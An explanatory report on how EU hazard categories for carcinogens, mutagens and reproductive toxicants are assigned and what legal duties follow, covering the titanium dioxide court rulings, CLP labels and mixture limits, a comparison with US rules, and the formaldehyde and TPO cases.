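Cells called macrophages clean the deepest parts of the lung by engulfing particles and carrying them away. If an animal inhales too much dust, these cells fill up and clearance slows, which is called lung overload. The dust that remains causes lasting inflammation, which can eventually lead to tumours. Many dusts that dissolve poorly can cause tumours in rats this way, even if they are otherwise fairly harmless.

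RIVM (2025), the Dutch public health institute, reports that scientists still disagree about what tumours in rats with dust-overloaded lungs mean for people. RAC believes that the same process can occur in humans. Others argue that rat lungs respond differently, and that people are unlikely to inhale enough dust to reach overload. If the overload in an experiment was excessive, the tumours may be due only to the amount of dust used, which would make them weak evidence about the substance, like tumours at severely toxic doses.

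RAC relied most on one inhalation experiment in rats, the Heinrich study. It therefore had to estimate how full the animals' macrophages had been. Researchers can weigh the dust in a lung, but what matters is the space that it takes up. Converting weight to volume requires a density:

share of macrophage volume filled = mass of dust ÷ (density of dust × total volume of macrophages)

Suppose a rat's lungs contain 40 mg of titanium dioxide and its macrophages have a total volume of 25 cubic millimetres (both figures are invented). Solid titanium dioxide has a density of about 4 mg per cubic millimetre, so the dust takes up 10 cubic millimetres and fills 40% of the macrophages' volume.

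RAC used the standard density of individual titanium dioxide particles, but very small particles stick together in clumps (agglomerates) with empty space between the particles. If half of each clump is empty, its density is only 2 mg per cubic millimetre, and the same 40 mg takes up 20 cubic millimetres, or 80% of the macrophages' volume. Assessors who considered an overload excessive above 60% would accept the study on the first calculation and doubt it on the second.

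RAC concluded that the overload in the Heinrich study was not excessive and that the results were reliable. It did not examine whether clumping of the particles changed the calculation. Ignoring the clumps makes the overload look smaller than it was, by an amount that depends on how loosely the particles packed together in the rats' lungs.

### The General Court's judgment

The authorities have wide discretion on complex scientific questions, such as whether a substance causes cancer. EU courts can intervene only if the authorities made a manifest error of assessment, misused their powers or clearly exceeded their discretion. The authorities must also be able to show that they took all the relevant factors into account.

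On 23 November 2022, the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts involved, annulled the classification. It found that RAC, and therefore the Commission, had made a manifest error in accepting the Heinrich study as reliable, because RAC used a density that did not account for clumping. It also found that titanium dioxide lacks the "intrinsic property" to cause cancer that CLP requires for classification as a carcinogen.

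The Commission and France appealed in February 2023. They argued that RAC had weighed many studies together, so the court was wrong to call one of them decisive. They also argued that the court had exceeded its role by making its own scientific assessment and had misunderstood what an intrinsic property is.

The annulment did not take effect at once. An appeal does not normally suspend a General Court judgment, but under the Court's Statute, a judgment that annuls a regulation takes effect only if the appeal fails. Suppliers therefore had to apply the classification from October 2021 until August 2025, including for almost three years after the General Court had found it unlawful.

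### The appeal

Before the Court of Justice rules on such an appeal, one of its advocates general may give an independent opinion, which the judges need not follow. On 6 February 2025, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the Court to overturn the annulment, as Bergeson and Hutton (2025) report in *EU Advocate General Recommends Overturning Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling*. In her view, the General Court had exceeded its role by disagreeing with how the authorities assessed a relevant factor, rather than finding that they had overlooked one.

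The Court of Justice dismissed the appeals on 1 August 2025. It agreed with the General Court that the Heinrich study had been decisive for RAC's opinion. A committee can weigh all the evidence and still give one study decisive weight.

The Court of Justice also upheld the annulment, but on a narrower ground. RAC had not taken into account all the relevant factors when it assessed the study, because it had not examined whether the particles' tendency to clump could affect the overload calculation (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification*, 2025). That omission was enough to make the classification unlawful.

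The Court of Justice agreed with the Advocate General that the General Court had gone too far by deciding that RAC's density value was inappropriate because clumps are less dense than single particles. Choosing the right value requires a scientific assessment, which is for RAC and the Commission to make. A court may find that RAC never considered clumping, but it may not decide what density RAC should have used.

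These two kinds of review are hard to separate. A judge who finds that RAC should have considered clumping has already accepted that clumping is relevant, which is partly a scientific judgement. ALTIUS similarly argues that to identify an error, a court often has to look at the considerations that determine the correct answer. The distinction still matters for what happens next, because RAC remains free to study the clumps and conclude that Category 2 was right.

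### The open question about intrinsic properties

The Court of Justice did not decide whether titanium dioxide has an intrinsic property to cause cancer. The General Court had ruled on that question only for completeness, and the error over the Heinrich study was enough on its own to annul the classification.

CLP does not define the term. The General Court reasoned that the tumours come from the accumulation of enough titanium dioxide particles to overwhelm the lung's clearance, not from the particles in themselves. Other dusts of low toxicity have the same effect. The Advocate General read the term more widely, to include hazards that arise from a substance's form, physical state or use. RIVM supports RAC's similar position that physical characteristics can justify a health classification, and regrets that the Court did not settle the matter.

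The General Court's argument about quantity is hard to reconcile with the rest of CLP. Every poison needs a large enough dose to do harm, and classification does not consider how much people actually inhale. The court's argument about other dusts is stronger. If any fine, insoluble dust can cause the same tumours, the cause seems to be particle size, and classifying titanium dioxide alone singles out one dust among many. But a warning is just as useful to a worker who breathes the powder, whether the harm comes from the substance itself or the size of its particles. CLP also allows a harmonised entry to cover only one form of a substance, which fits the Advocate General's view that a form can have a hazard of its own.

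The uncertainty affects other materials. pinfa's *Classification of TiO2 powder annulled*, a notice from an association of flame retardant makers, lists talc and mineral flame retardants among those for which it matters. Mayer Brown (2025), the law firm that represented titanium dioxide manufacturers, maintains that the General Court's finding still stands. This is correct in that no higher court has overturned it, but none has endorsed it either. If an authority tries to classify another fine dust because of lung overload, its opponents will probably cite the finding.

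### Accountability or a higher cost of caution

Lawyers who welcome the judgment see it as a proper check on officials. Mayer Brown, whose clients won the case, presents it as keeping regulators accountable for scientific errors. ALTIUS similarly concludes that the authorities have broad discretion but must give a well-reasoned analysis that deals with every relevant factor. There is a good case for this view, because a harmonised category binds every supplier, and one who disagrees cannot simply label the product differently. If courts refused to review the scientific reasoning, an EU-wide classification could rest on a basic mistake that nobody outside the Commission had the power to correct.

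The opposing concern is that such review makes it harder for authorities to act on suspicion. The Commission and France made the legal argument that the General Court had replaced the experts' assessment with its own, and the Advocate General largely agreed. On public health grounds, RIVM supports Category 2 as a precaution because it thinks current knowledge cannot rule out lung tumours in people after high exposure. It also expects the ruling to influence how authorities evaluate comparable substances, and thinks scientific opinions need more precise language.

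The judgment places only a modest direct burden on RAC. The committee could have calculated the overload with more than one density and explained whether the study was still reliable in each case. It did not have to prove that titanium dioxide causes cancer in humans, and the Court did not raise the standard of evidence for Category 2. As ALTIUS explains the test, challengers can rely on an overlooked factor only if it could have changed the overall assessment enough to make the decision implausible.

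The indirect effect is probably greater, especially for Category 2, which covers suspected hazards. A Category 2 classification often depends on one or two studies with known weaknesses, so a mistake about one study can be enough to overturn it. A substance in Category 1B usually has several positive studies and is more likely to keep its category if one of them is discredited. CLP's list of factors that may affect a carcinogen's category is also open-ended, so a company with enough money can look for many possible omissions. RAC can protect itself by explaining more of its choices, but writing longer opinions would further slow an already slow procedure.

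The judgment does not show that inhaled titanium dioxide is safe. eco-INSTITUT (2025), a German product-testing laboratory, notes that the classification became invalid immediately and that the entry will disappear from Annex VI. Without a harmonised entry, suppliers must again apply the criteria themselves, and they may conclude that no cancer warning is necessary. France or another member state could submit a new dossier that deals with clumping. The procedure would then restart, more than nine years after the first proposal, and could take another four or five years to produce a binding category.

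## From category to label and mixture limit

A substance's category has two main consequences under CLP. It determines the wording of the label and how much of the substance a mixture can contain before the mixture needs the same kind of warning. Many chemicals reach their users in paints, glues and cleaning products, so the limit for mixtures often matters more than the label on the pure substance.

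### The label

CLP's table of label elements for carcinogens, reproduced in REACH Online's *Label elements for carcinogenicity*, has one column for Categories 1A and 1B and another for Category 2.

| Label element | Categories 1A and 1B | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pictogram | Health hazard | Health hazard |
| Signal word | Danger | Warning |
| Hazard statement | H350: May cause cancer | H351: Suspected of causing cancer |
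| Precautionary statements | P201, P202, P280, P308+P313, P405, P501 | The same |

The labels for a suspected and a proven carcinogen differ only in the signal word and the hazard statement. Both carry the same precautionary statements, which tell users to obtain special instructions, read the safety precautions before handling the product, wear protective equipment, get medical advice if exposed or concerned, lock the product away and dispose of it properly. That is reasonable, because gloves and a locked cupboard are cheap enough to justify on suspicion. But a worker who follows the instructions will handle both products the same way, so the category mainly affects how alarming the label is.

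Because 1A and 1B share a label, a reader cannot tell from it whether the evidence came from people or animals. The category appears in the safety data sheet, a longer document that suppliers give to business customers. The word "may" on the label is also ambiguous. On a known carcinogen, it means some exposed people will get cancer and others will not, but a reader could easily think scientists are unsure whether the substance causes cancer.

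Carcinogens that act only when inhaled have a separate code, H350i (ECHA, *Guidance on the Application of the CLP Criteria*, 2017).

The labels for mutagens and reproductive toxicants follow the same pattern. According to CNRS, a Category 1 mutagen has "Danger" and "May cause genetic defects", and a Category 2 mutagen has "Warning" and "Suspected of causing genetic defects". Endocrine disruptors also have "Danger" or "Warning" and a matching pair of statements, but even a known endocrine disruptor has no pictogram for that hazard, although a suspected carcinogen has one. The European Commission decided to wait until the UN agrees on a pictogram for endocrine disruptors, to avoid interfering with the existing symbols.

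### Generic concentration limits

A generic concentration limit is the share of a classified ingredient at which the mixture takes on that ingredient's classification. The table gives the limits in CLP, by weight for solids and liquids and by volume for gases.

| Ingredient | Category 1 (including 1A and 1B) | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Carcinogen | 0.1% | 1% |
| Germ cell mutagen | 0.1% | 1% |
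| Reproductive toxicant | 0.3% | 3% |
| Endocrine disruptor, human health | 0.1% | 1% |
| Endocrine disruptor, environment | 0.1% | 1% |

The limits for endocrine disruptors have applied to new mixtures since May 2026. Mixtures that were already on the market have until May 2028.

A mixture that contains an ingredient at or above the limit gets that ingredient's category. A glue with 0.1% of a Category 1B carcinogen is also a Category 1B carcinogen, with the same signal word and hazard statement as the pure substance. Dilution reduces the risk to the user but does not change the evidence that the ingredient causes cancer.

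The supplier checks each ingredient separately and does not add up their shares. According to REACH Online's *Classification criteria for mixtures*, a mixture is a carcinogen when "at least one ingredient" reaches its limit. A product with eight different Category 1B carcinogens at 0.09% each therefore needs no cancer warning, although carcinogens make up 0.72% of it. For other hazard classes, such as eye damage, suppliers add up the shares of the harmful ingredients and compare the total with the limit.

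CLP allows suppliers to use tests of the finished product, case by case, when the tests demonstrate effects that the data on the ingredients did not establish. A test can therefore add a cancer warning, but a negative result is unlikely to remove the classification, because the wording does not clearly provide for that.

### Six mixtures compared

Suppose a supplier sells a product with one hazardous ingredient to professional users in the EU, and only the generic limits apply to that ingredient. The table shows the result at three concentrations, first with the ingredient in Category 1B and then in Category 2.

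| Share of ingredient | Ingredient's category | Mixture's classification | Cancer warning on the label | Safety data sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1B | None | None | Not required |
| 0.05% | 2 | None | None | Not required |
| 0.5% | 1B | Category 1B | "Danger", H350 | Required |
| 0.5% | 2 | None | None | On request |
| 5% | 1B | Category 1B | "Danger", H350 | Required |
| 5% | 2 | Category 2 | "Warning", H351 | Required |

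At 0.05% the category makes no difference, and at 5% it changes only the wording of the label. At 0.5% it determines whether there is any cancer warning. If a new mouse study moved the ingredient from Category 2 to 1B, the 0.5% product would go from having no cancer warning to being labelled "Danger: May cause cancer", even though its recipe hadn't changed. To avoid the warning, the manufacturer would have to remove more than four fifths of the ingredient.

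The safety data sheet has a lower threshold than the label. If an unclassified mixture contains at least 0.1% of a Category 2 carcinogen, the supplier must provide a sheet to a customer who asks for one. This helps only customers who know to ask, and the label has no cancer warning to prompt them.

### Certainty and potency

The limit for a suspected carcinogen is ten times the limit for a presumed one because the evidence is weaker, not because suspected carcinogens are a tenth as potent. The start of this report compared two solvents, one in Category 1B with a weak effect and one in Category 2 with a possibly stronger one. A product with 0.1% of the first must be labelled "Danger", while a product with 0.9% of the second needs no warning. If the second does cause cancer and is five times as potent as the first, the unlabelled product has about 45 times the capacity to cause cancer, because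 it also contains nine times as much carcinogen.

A more lenient limit for suspected carcinogens can still make sense, because some of them will turn out to be harmless. If harm rises in proportion to concentration and potency is the same on average, the expected harm from a mixture is proportional to:

probability that the ingredient causes cancer × concentration

Suppose that 90% of Category 1B substances cause cancer in people. Expected harm at the Category 1B limit of 0.1% would then equal expected harm at the Category 2 limit of 1% only if 9% of Category 2 substances also did so. If half of Category 2 substances did, their limit would have to be 0.18% to match. These probabilities are invented, and the CLP criteria do not give any. The ratio between the limits is ten in all five rows of the table, although the hazards and the tests for them are very different, so it looks more like a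 convention than an estimate.

Official guidance can add to the confusion between certainty and potency. *The codification of hazard and its impact on the hazard versus risk controversy* argues that, because benign tumours usually lead to a Category 2 classification, the category can seem to be for weaker carcinogens.

### Specific concentration limits

CLP accounts for potency through specific concentration limits, which replace the generic limit for a particular substance. Like the carcinogen criteria, REACH Online's *Article 10* requires more evidence to relax a requirement than to tighten it. A supplier must set a lower limit if adequate and reliable information shows that the hazard is evident below the generic limit. It may set a higher limit only in exceptional circumstances, with information that is adequate, reliable and conclusive.

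Suppliers cannot set their own limits for a hazard that already has a harmonised classification, so a specific limit for a carcinogen, mutagen or reproductive toxicant is usually in the substance's Annex VI entry. A company that makes a mixture checks that entry first and uses the generic limit if the entry has no specific one.

*A framework for chemical safety assessment incorporating new approach methodologies within REACH* explains that assessors set specific limits by sorting substances into high, medium and low potency groups. For carcinogens they use the T25, the daily dose that causes tumours in 25% of animals after correcting for tumours that would have occurred anyway. For reproductive toxicants they use the ED10, the dose at which 10% of animals show the effect.

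The invented rat study from the section on assigning categories can serve as an example. Tumours appeared in 15 of 50 dosed males (30%) and 2 of 50 controls (4%). Suppose that the dose was 40 mg per kilogram of body weight a day. The calculation first finds the share of otherwise tumour-free animals in which the solvent caused a tumour, then scales the dose to 25%:

(30 − 4) ÷ (100 − 4) = 27%

T25 = 40 × 25 ÷ 27 ≈ 37 mg/kg a day

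*A new approach to the classification of carcinogenicity* places the potency boundaries for oral doses at 1 and 100 mg/kg, which would give the solvent medium potency. If the same tumours had appeared at 0.5 mg/kg a day, the T25 would be about 0.46 mg/kg and the potency would be high, which would support a limit below the generic one. The solvent would be in Category 2 in both cases, because the evidence would still be one experiment in one sex.

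Potency therefore changes the concentration at which the warning appears, but not its wording. Similarly, ECHA accepts that fast-developing tumours often indicate a potent carcinogen, but says that the speed of development does not materially affect the category.

Specific limits only partly solve the problem. A potent substance keeps the generic limit until someone sets a specific one, and a potency estimate is only as reliable as the study behind it. Reliability is a particular concern in Category 2, where assessors may doubt the only experiment that could supply a T25. *A new approach to the classification of carcinogenicity* proposes building potency into the classification itself. That proposal is part of a wider dispute about whether evidence should determine duties at all.

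### The US Hazard Communication Standard

In the United States, the Hazard Communication Standard requires companies to classify workplace chemicals and to inform employers and workers about the hazards. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) brought the current version into effect in July 2024. The standard has the same three grades for carcinogens as CLP, with the same signal words and hazard statements. Its limits for mixtures are different, and the table compares them with those in CLP.

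| Ingredient | EU limit | US limit |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 carcinogen | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Category 2 carcinogen | 1% | 0.1%, with the label warning optional below 1% |
| Category 1 reproductive toxicant | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Category 2 reproductive toxicant | 3% | 0.1% |

Of the six mixtures above, only the one with 0.5% of a Category 2 carcinogen is treated differently in the United States. In the EU it is unclassified, and the customer gets a safety data sheet only on request. Under OSHA's rules (OSHA, 2026), it is a Category 2 carcinogen, and the supplier must include the information in the safety data sheet, but a warning on the label is optional. An American employer receives the information without asking, but a worker who looks only at the container may see no warning.

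The difference is larger for reproductive toxicants. The US standard sets the same limit for both categories, even though the evidence for the second is weaker. A mixture with 2% of a suspected reproductive toxicant needs a warning in an American factory but not in a European one. Both rules follow the GHS, which offers both sets of limits and lets each authority choose. If governments agreed on evidence grades for AI capabilities, they would still have to negotiate separately what each grade requires.

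American law also attaches a duty to evidence too weak for Category 2. If the evidence as a whole does not meet the criteria but one sound study found a statistically significant link to cancer, the supplier must note that study on the safety data sheet, according to the SCHC-OSHA Alliance. The alliance also says that a company may rely on the carcinogen lists of IARC or the US National Toxicology Program instead of applying the criteria. If OSHA has determined that a chemical is a carcinogen, the company must classify it as one.

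The two systems also cover different products. CLP applies to both household and industrial chemicals, while the US standard does not require labels on consumer products that fall under federal consumer safety labelling rules. A tin of varnish containing a Category 2 carcinogen could therefore need a GHS-style warning in a European shop but not in an American one, even if both governments agreed about the evidence.

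## From category to bans, permits and workplace duties

The most expensive consequences of a category come from EU laws other than CLP. Officials who apply these laws do not normally reassess the toxicology, so the wording of each law determines what a company must do at a given strength of evidence. The table shows the main duties in force in December 2026 for carcinogens, mutagens and reproductive toxicants.

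| Law | 1A (known) | 1B (presumed) | 2 (suspected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REACH Annex XVII, entries 28 to 30 (supply to the public) | Ban at or above the concentration limit, once the Commission lists the substance | As 1A | No ban |
| REACH Article 57 (substances of very high concern) | Authorities may list the substance, which can lead to a permit requirement | As 1A | The category is not a ground for listing |
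| Carcinogens, Mutagens and Reprotoxic Substances Directive | Employers must replace the substance where technically possible, or else enclose it or cut exposure | As 1A | Only the general rules on chemicals at work |
| Pregnant Workers Directive | Employers must assess the risk to pregnant and breastfeeding workers | As 1A | As 1A |
| Young Workers Directive | No work with harmful exposure for under-18s, with exceptions for training | As 1A | As 1A for carcinogens and mutagens only |
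| Cosmetics Regulation, Article 15 | Ban unless the use meets four conditions, including safety | As 1A | Ban unless a scientific committee finds the use safe |
| Pesticides Regulation: carcinogens and reproductive toxicants | No approval unless exposure is negligible | As 1A, with a wider emergency exception | Normal risk assessment, but no "low-risk" status |
| Pesticides Regulation: mutagens | No approval | As 1A | Normal risk assessment, but no "low-risk" status |
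| Biocides Regulation | No approval unless the risk is negligible, the substance is essential or refusal would do disproportionate harm | As 1A | Normal risk assessment, but no simplified authorisation |
| Toy Safety Directive | Ban above the concentration limit in parts that children can reach, unless a committee finds the use safe and there is no suitable alternative | As 1A | The same ban, but no test of alternatives |

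The link between category and duty can be automatic, rebuttable or procedural. Under an automatic link, the category alone triggers a ban. Under a rebuttable link, a company can avoid the ban by showing, for example, that exposure is negligible, or by convincing a scientific committee that its use is safe. A procedural link only starts a further assessment, after which the authorities decide whether to impose any duty.

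### Automatic bans

Entries 28, 29 and 30 of REACH's Annex XVII cover carcinogens, mutagens and reproductive toxicants in Category 1. Nobody may supply these substances, or mixtures that contain them at or above the CLP concentration limit, to the general public. A supplier may provide a paint stripper with 0.1% of a Category 1B carcinogen to a professional decorator, in a can marked as restricted to professional users, but not to a householder. The ban applies even if the householder would use it outdoors and wear gloves.

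For most REACH restrictions, ECHA's committees first examine the risk from a substance's actual uses and the costs of restricting them. Article 68 of REACH lets the Commission skip this step for consumer uses of Category 1 CMR substances. The Commission still has to add each substance to an appendix, and it does so in batches, so the ban can start long after the substance is classified.

Legislators wrote some exceptions into the entries. Petrol can contain up to 1% benzene, a known carcinogen, and drivers can buy it only because motor fuels are exempt. Artists' paints are also exempt, as are medicines and cosmetics, which have their own laws. But under the entries, a company can't obtain an exception by showing that its product is safe.

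The Pesticides Regulation is even stricter about mutagens. The EU does not approve an active substance in mutagenicity Category 1A or 1B, even if nobody would come into contact with it.

### Bans that a company can rebut

A pesticide ingredient that is a Category 1 carcinogen or reproductive toxicant can still get approval if human exposure is negligible. Exposure counts as negligible if the product is used in a closed system or in other conditions that exclude contact with people, and if food residues are no higher than a default limit, generally 0.01 mg per kilogram. Few products sprayed on open fields could meet both conditions.

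The Biocides Regulation, which covers disinfectants, wood preservatives and similar products, is more flexible. An active substance in Category 1 can get approval on any of three grounds: the risk is negligible under realistic worst-case conditions, the substance is essential to control a serious danger to health or the environment, or refusing it would harm society disproportionately. The last two grounds allow approval even if the risk to users is more than negligible. The general public still cannot buy a biocidal product that is itself in Category 1.

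Toy law extends the ban to suspected hazards. The EU exempts nickel metal, a Category 2 carcinogen, when it is used in stainless steel or in parts that carry electric current. A new Toy Safety Regulation will replace the current directive in August 2030. It keeps the ban on all three CMR categories and extends it to endocrine disruptors.

In all these laws, putting a substance in Category 1 shifts the burden of proof to the company. An authority usually needs evidence of risk before it can intervene against an ordinary chemical. For a Category 1 substance, the company has to produce evidence for allowing its use, and the ban stands if nobody does.

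### Listing and permits under REACH

Under Article 57 of REACH, a Category 1 CMR substance can become a "substance of very high concern". A member state or ECHA proposes it, and a committee of member states decides whether to put it on the Candidate List. Listing brings some immediate duties. For example, if a sofa contains more than 0.1% of the substance, the supplier must disclose this within 45 days of a consumer asking.

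ECHA may then recommend the substance for authorisation, and the Commission may add it to Annex XIV of REACH. After a fixed date, companies can use the substance only with a permit. The applicant must show either that it adequately controls the risk, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. Only the second option is available for carcinogens and mutagens with no safe dose.

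The category makes a substance eligible for this process, but someone has to start it, and a substance can stay on the Candidate List for years without its use requiring a permit. The suspected-carcinogen category does not make a substance eligible. Authorities could in principle list a suspected carcinogen under a separate provision for substances of equivalent concern, but they would have to make the case for each substance individually.

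### Between suspected and presumed

Almost every law in the table treats 1A and 1B alike. If a law banned only 1A substances, regulators would have to wait until enough people had developed cancer for researchers to detect the link. Treating good animal studies as sufficient lets the EU act earlier, but the EU will also ban some substances that would never have harmed anyone.

The main exception is in pesticide law. If farmers have no other way to contain a serious danger to plant health, the EU can approve for up to five years a substance that fails the negligible-exposure test. This exception covers reproductive toxicants in category 1B but not 1A, and carcinogens only if they are in 1B and have a safe dose.

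The invented solvent from the section on assigning categories shows how uneven the consequences are. When the only evidence is tumours in male rats, it is in Category 2 and a shop can sell it to anyone. A second positive study, in mice, moves it to 1B. The shop will then have to stop selling it to the public once the Commission lists it. Employers must look for a substitute, and the solvent becomes eligible for the Candidate List. Two studies of exposed workers later move it to 1A, with almost no further legal consequences.

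Companies therefore have far more reason to dispute the boundary between Category 2 and 1B than the one between 1B and 1A. No intermediate set of duties applies to a substance that falls just short of 1B.

Category 2 has legal effects mostly for products people put on their bodies, for toys, and for workers who are pregnant or under 18. Legislators seem to have acted on weaker evidence where the people exposed are more vulnerable or have less reason to accept the exposure.

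The laws also differ in whose classification counts. Article 57 and the main workplace directive apply to any substance that meets the CLP criteria, even if only the supplier has classified it. Entries 28 to 30 and the cosmetics ban require a harmonised classification. If a supplier classifies its ingredient as 1B, the workers who handle it get the stronger protection immediately, but people who use it in a face cream may wait years for the authorities to agree.

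### Duties at work

The Carcinogens, Mutagens and Reprotoxic Substances Directive (2004/37/EC) ranks the measures employers must take for Category 1 substances. They must replace the substance with a less dangerous one if that is technically possible. Otherwise they must use a closed system or, if that is not possible either, reduce exposure as far as technically feasible. They must also restrict access to the area, train workers and offer health checks. Records of exposure to carcinogens and mutagens must remain available for 40 years. The directive has covered reproductive toxicants since 2022, with somewhat lighter duties for those that have a safe dose.

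Employers have more discretion over Category 2 substances. The Chemical Agents Directive covers these along with other hazardous chemicals. Substitution is also preferred under this directive, but the employer first assesses the risk and needs to take only basic precautions if the risk is slight. Under the stricter directive, high cost alone does not excuse an employer from replacing a carcinogen.

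Some substances also have binding limits on their concentration in workplace air. Legislators negotiate these limits substance by substance, using estimates of harm and cost rather than deriving them from the category, and add them to the directive's annexes. On 6 October 2026 the European Parliament voted by 499 to 49, with 104 abstentions, for new limits on chemicals used in the battery, steel, chemical and textile industries. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amending Directive 2004/37/EC as regards the addition of substances* (2026) gives the expected benefit across the EU as about 1,700 fewer lung cancers over 40 years, or roughly 43 a year, and 19,000 fewer other illnesses over the same period. Member states approved the limits on 19 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Council greenlights measures to protect workers from exposure to hazardous substances* (2026).

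### Article 15 of the Cosmetics Regulation

Article 15 bans CMR substances of every category from cosmetics but has different exemption tests for suspected hazards and for known or presumed ones. A Category 2 substance needs only a finding from the Scientific Committee on Consumer Safety (SCCS), a group of independent experts who advise the Commission, that it is safe for use in cosmetics. A substance in 1A or 1B must meet four conditions under the rules in force:

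- It complies with EU food safety requirements.
- An analysis shows that no suitable alternative is available.
- The application is for a particular use with known exposure.
- The SCCS has found that use safe, considering exposure from other sources and vulnerable groups.

The SCCS must also reassess an exempted Category 1 substance at least every five years.

Titanium dioxide met the test for using a Category 2 substance in cosmetics. While it was classified as a suspected carcinogen by inhalation, the SCCS accepted up to 25% of it in loose face powder after considering how much powder a person would breathe in, and the Commission allowed that use.

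Zinc pyrithione, an anti-dandruff ingredient, is in Category 1B for reproductive toxicity. In 2020 the SCCS found it safe at up to 1% in rinse-off hair products, but the Commission banned it in cosmetics from March 2022 because companies had not shown that there were no suitable alternatives, as the stricter test requires. The SCCS's finding would have been enough for a Category 2 substance.

The best defence of asking about alternatives after the SCCS has found a use safe is that the committee may be wrong about exposure or the safe dose, and a mistake does more harm if the substance really is toxic to people. The extra test can otherwise seem illogical, because the SCCS has already assumed that the hazard is real and judged the exposure too low to matter, so stronger evidence of the hazard should not change its conclusion.

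Suppose, using invented figures for illustration, that 90% of Category 1B substances and half of Category 2 substances are toxic to people, and that 5% of the committee's findings underestimate exposure badly enough to cause harm. Then 4.5% of approved uses would be harmful for Category 1B and 2.5% for Category 2. This difference supports more caution with 1B, but approving a Category 2 substance on a safety finding alone would still expose consumers to some risk, even if a safer ingredient is available.

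### Formaldehyde

Manufacturers use formaldehyde in resins for wood panels and, dissolved in water, as a disinfectant and preservative. For years, the EU listed it as a suspected carcinogen. France proposed Category 1A, in line with IARC's view that it is a known human carcinogen, but in 2012 RAC chose 1B. The Commission adopted that category in June 2014, and it applied from January 2016. The table shows the effects of the change.

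| Area | In Category 2 | In Category 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Sale to the public | No ban based on the category | Ban on mixtures with 0.1% or more |
| Work | General rules and national exposure limits | Duty to substitute, and from July 2021 an EU limit of 0.3 parts per million in air |
| Cosmetics | Up to 0.2% as a preservative and 5% in nail hardeners | Full ban as an ingredient from June 2019 |
| Toys | Up to 1% under the general CMR rule | Up to 0.1%, with tighter limits from May 2021 for young children's toys |
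| Disinfectants | Normal risk assessment | No approval unless an exception applies |

The disagreement between France and RAC about 1A and 1B mattered little in practice, because these duties would all have been the same in 1A. Moving out of Category 2 changed all of them, but at different times. Article 15 gives the Commission 15 months to amend the cosmetics annexes after a classification, but the ban on formaldehyde came almost five years after the Commission adopted the new category. Hospitals, undertakers and embalmers had until July 2024 to meet the workplace limit.

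In 2020 the Commission approved formaldehyde for two groups of disinfectants, including those for animal housing, under the exceptions in the Biocides Regulation. The cosmetics ban applies to the substance named in the classification, so people can still be exposed to formaldehyde through cosmetics containing certain preservatives that slowly release it. Manufacturers must now state this on the label when the formaldehyde released exceeds a very low level.

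The category also did little to limit formaldehyde that evaporates from furniture and flooring, a common source of exposure at home. Entry 28 covers substances and mixtures, not finished goods such as wardrobes. The EU needed a separate restriction, which it adopted in 2023 on the basis of a full risk assessment. Since August 2026, formaldehyde released from new furniture may not exceed 0.062 mg per cubic metre of air under test conditions.

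### TPO in nail products

Trimethylbenzoyl diphenylphosphine oxide, or TPO, makes gel nail polish harden under a lamp. It was originally classified as a suspected reproductive toxicant because it damaged the testes of laboratory animals. In 2014 the EU's Scientific Committee on Consumer Safety (SCCS) found it safe at up to 5% in artificial nail products, and EU law allowed professionals to use it at that level.

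TPO later moved to Category 1B. ECHA added it to the Candidate List in June 2023, before the new harmonised category became law. It could do so because Article 57 requires only that a substance meets the criteria. The new category came into force in January 2024 and applied from 1 September 2025. On that date, a Commission regulation also banned TPO in cosmetics. Shops could not sell their remaining stock, and nail salons could not use products they had already bought.

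By 1 September 2025, the evidence that TPO can damage fertility had changed, and so had the legal test, although a customer's exposure to TPO was the same as before. The earlier finding that TPO was safe was no longer enough for an exemption. Any applicant would also have had to show that there was no suitable alternative, which would have been difficult because nail gels can use other hardening agents.

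The lack of a transition period is harder to justify. Nail gel containing TPO stayed on sale for 19 months after the new classification entered into force, although a danger serious enough to require destroying stock overnight should have ended sales sooner. If the risk was low enough to allow those 19 months, a few more to use up existing bottles would have added little. However, suppliers knew the new category and its starting date in January 2024, so they could have run down their stocks.

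### The 2025 simplification proposal

In July 2025 the Commission proposed changes to Article 15 as part of Omnibus VI, a package to simplify chemicals law. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) presented them as clarifying the exemption procedure after more than ten years of experience, without lowering safety. The proposal would change the legal consequences of the hazard categories in cosmetics law, but not the categories themselves.

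The Commission wanted to drop two of the four conditions for Category 1 substances. It considered the requirement to comply with food safety rules unsuitable for new ingredients not used in food, and the condition about a particular use redundant because the SCCS already looks at specific uses. The remaining conditions would be safety and the absence of suitable alternatives. The proposal also defined a suitable alternative in detail, including requirements on cost and supply. A stricter definition makes it easier for companies to keep using the original substance because fewer alternatives qualify.

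The Commission also proposed to exempt substances classified as CMR only when swallowed or inhaled, since people normally put cosmetics on their skin. Companies would have 12 months to stop placing products containing a newly banned substance on the market, and shops would have 24 months to clear their stock.

Member states agreed their position in late 2025. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) deleted the exemption for swallowing and inhalation and halved both phase-out periods. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of certain requirements and procedures for chemical products (Omnibus VI)*, Parliament voted in April 2026, by 540 to 60 with 45 abstentions, for phase-out periods that depended on why a substance could no longer be used in cosmetics. Negotiators reached a deal in June.

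The table gives phase-out periods in months. The first number in each cell is how long manufacturers and importers have to stop placing products on the market, and the second is how long shops have to stop selling them.

| Situation | Commission | Council | Parliament | Final deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No company requested an exemption | 12 / 24 | 6 / 12 | 6 / 15 | 6 / 12 |
| The SCCS found the use unsafe | 12 / 24 | 6 / 12 | 3 / 12 | 3 / 9 |
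| The use was safe, but a suitable alternative exists | 12 / 24 | 6 / 12 | 24 / 48 | 24 / 36 |

The final deal dropped the two conditions, as the Commission wanted, but kept the different treatment of the categories. According to the agreed text in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a Category 2 substance still needs only a finding of safety, while a Category 1A or 1B substance must also have no suitable alternative. In either category, a company has three months after a new classification enters into force to request an exemption. The European Parliament's press release on the deal, *Chemicals*, gives 12 months, but the agreed text and later reports give three.

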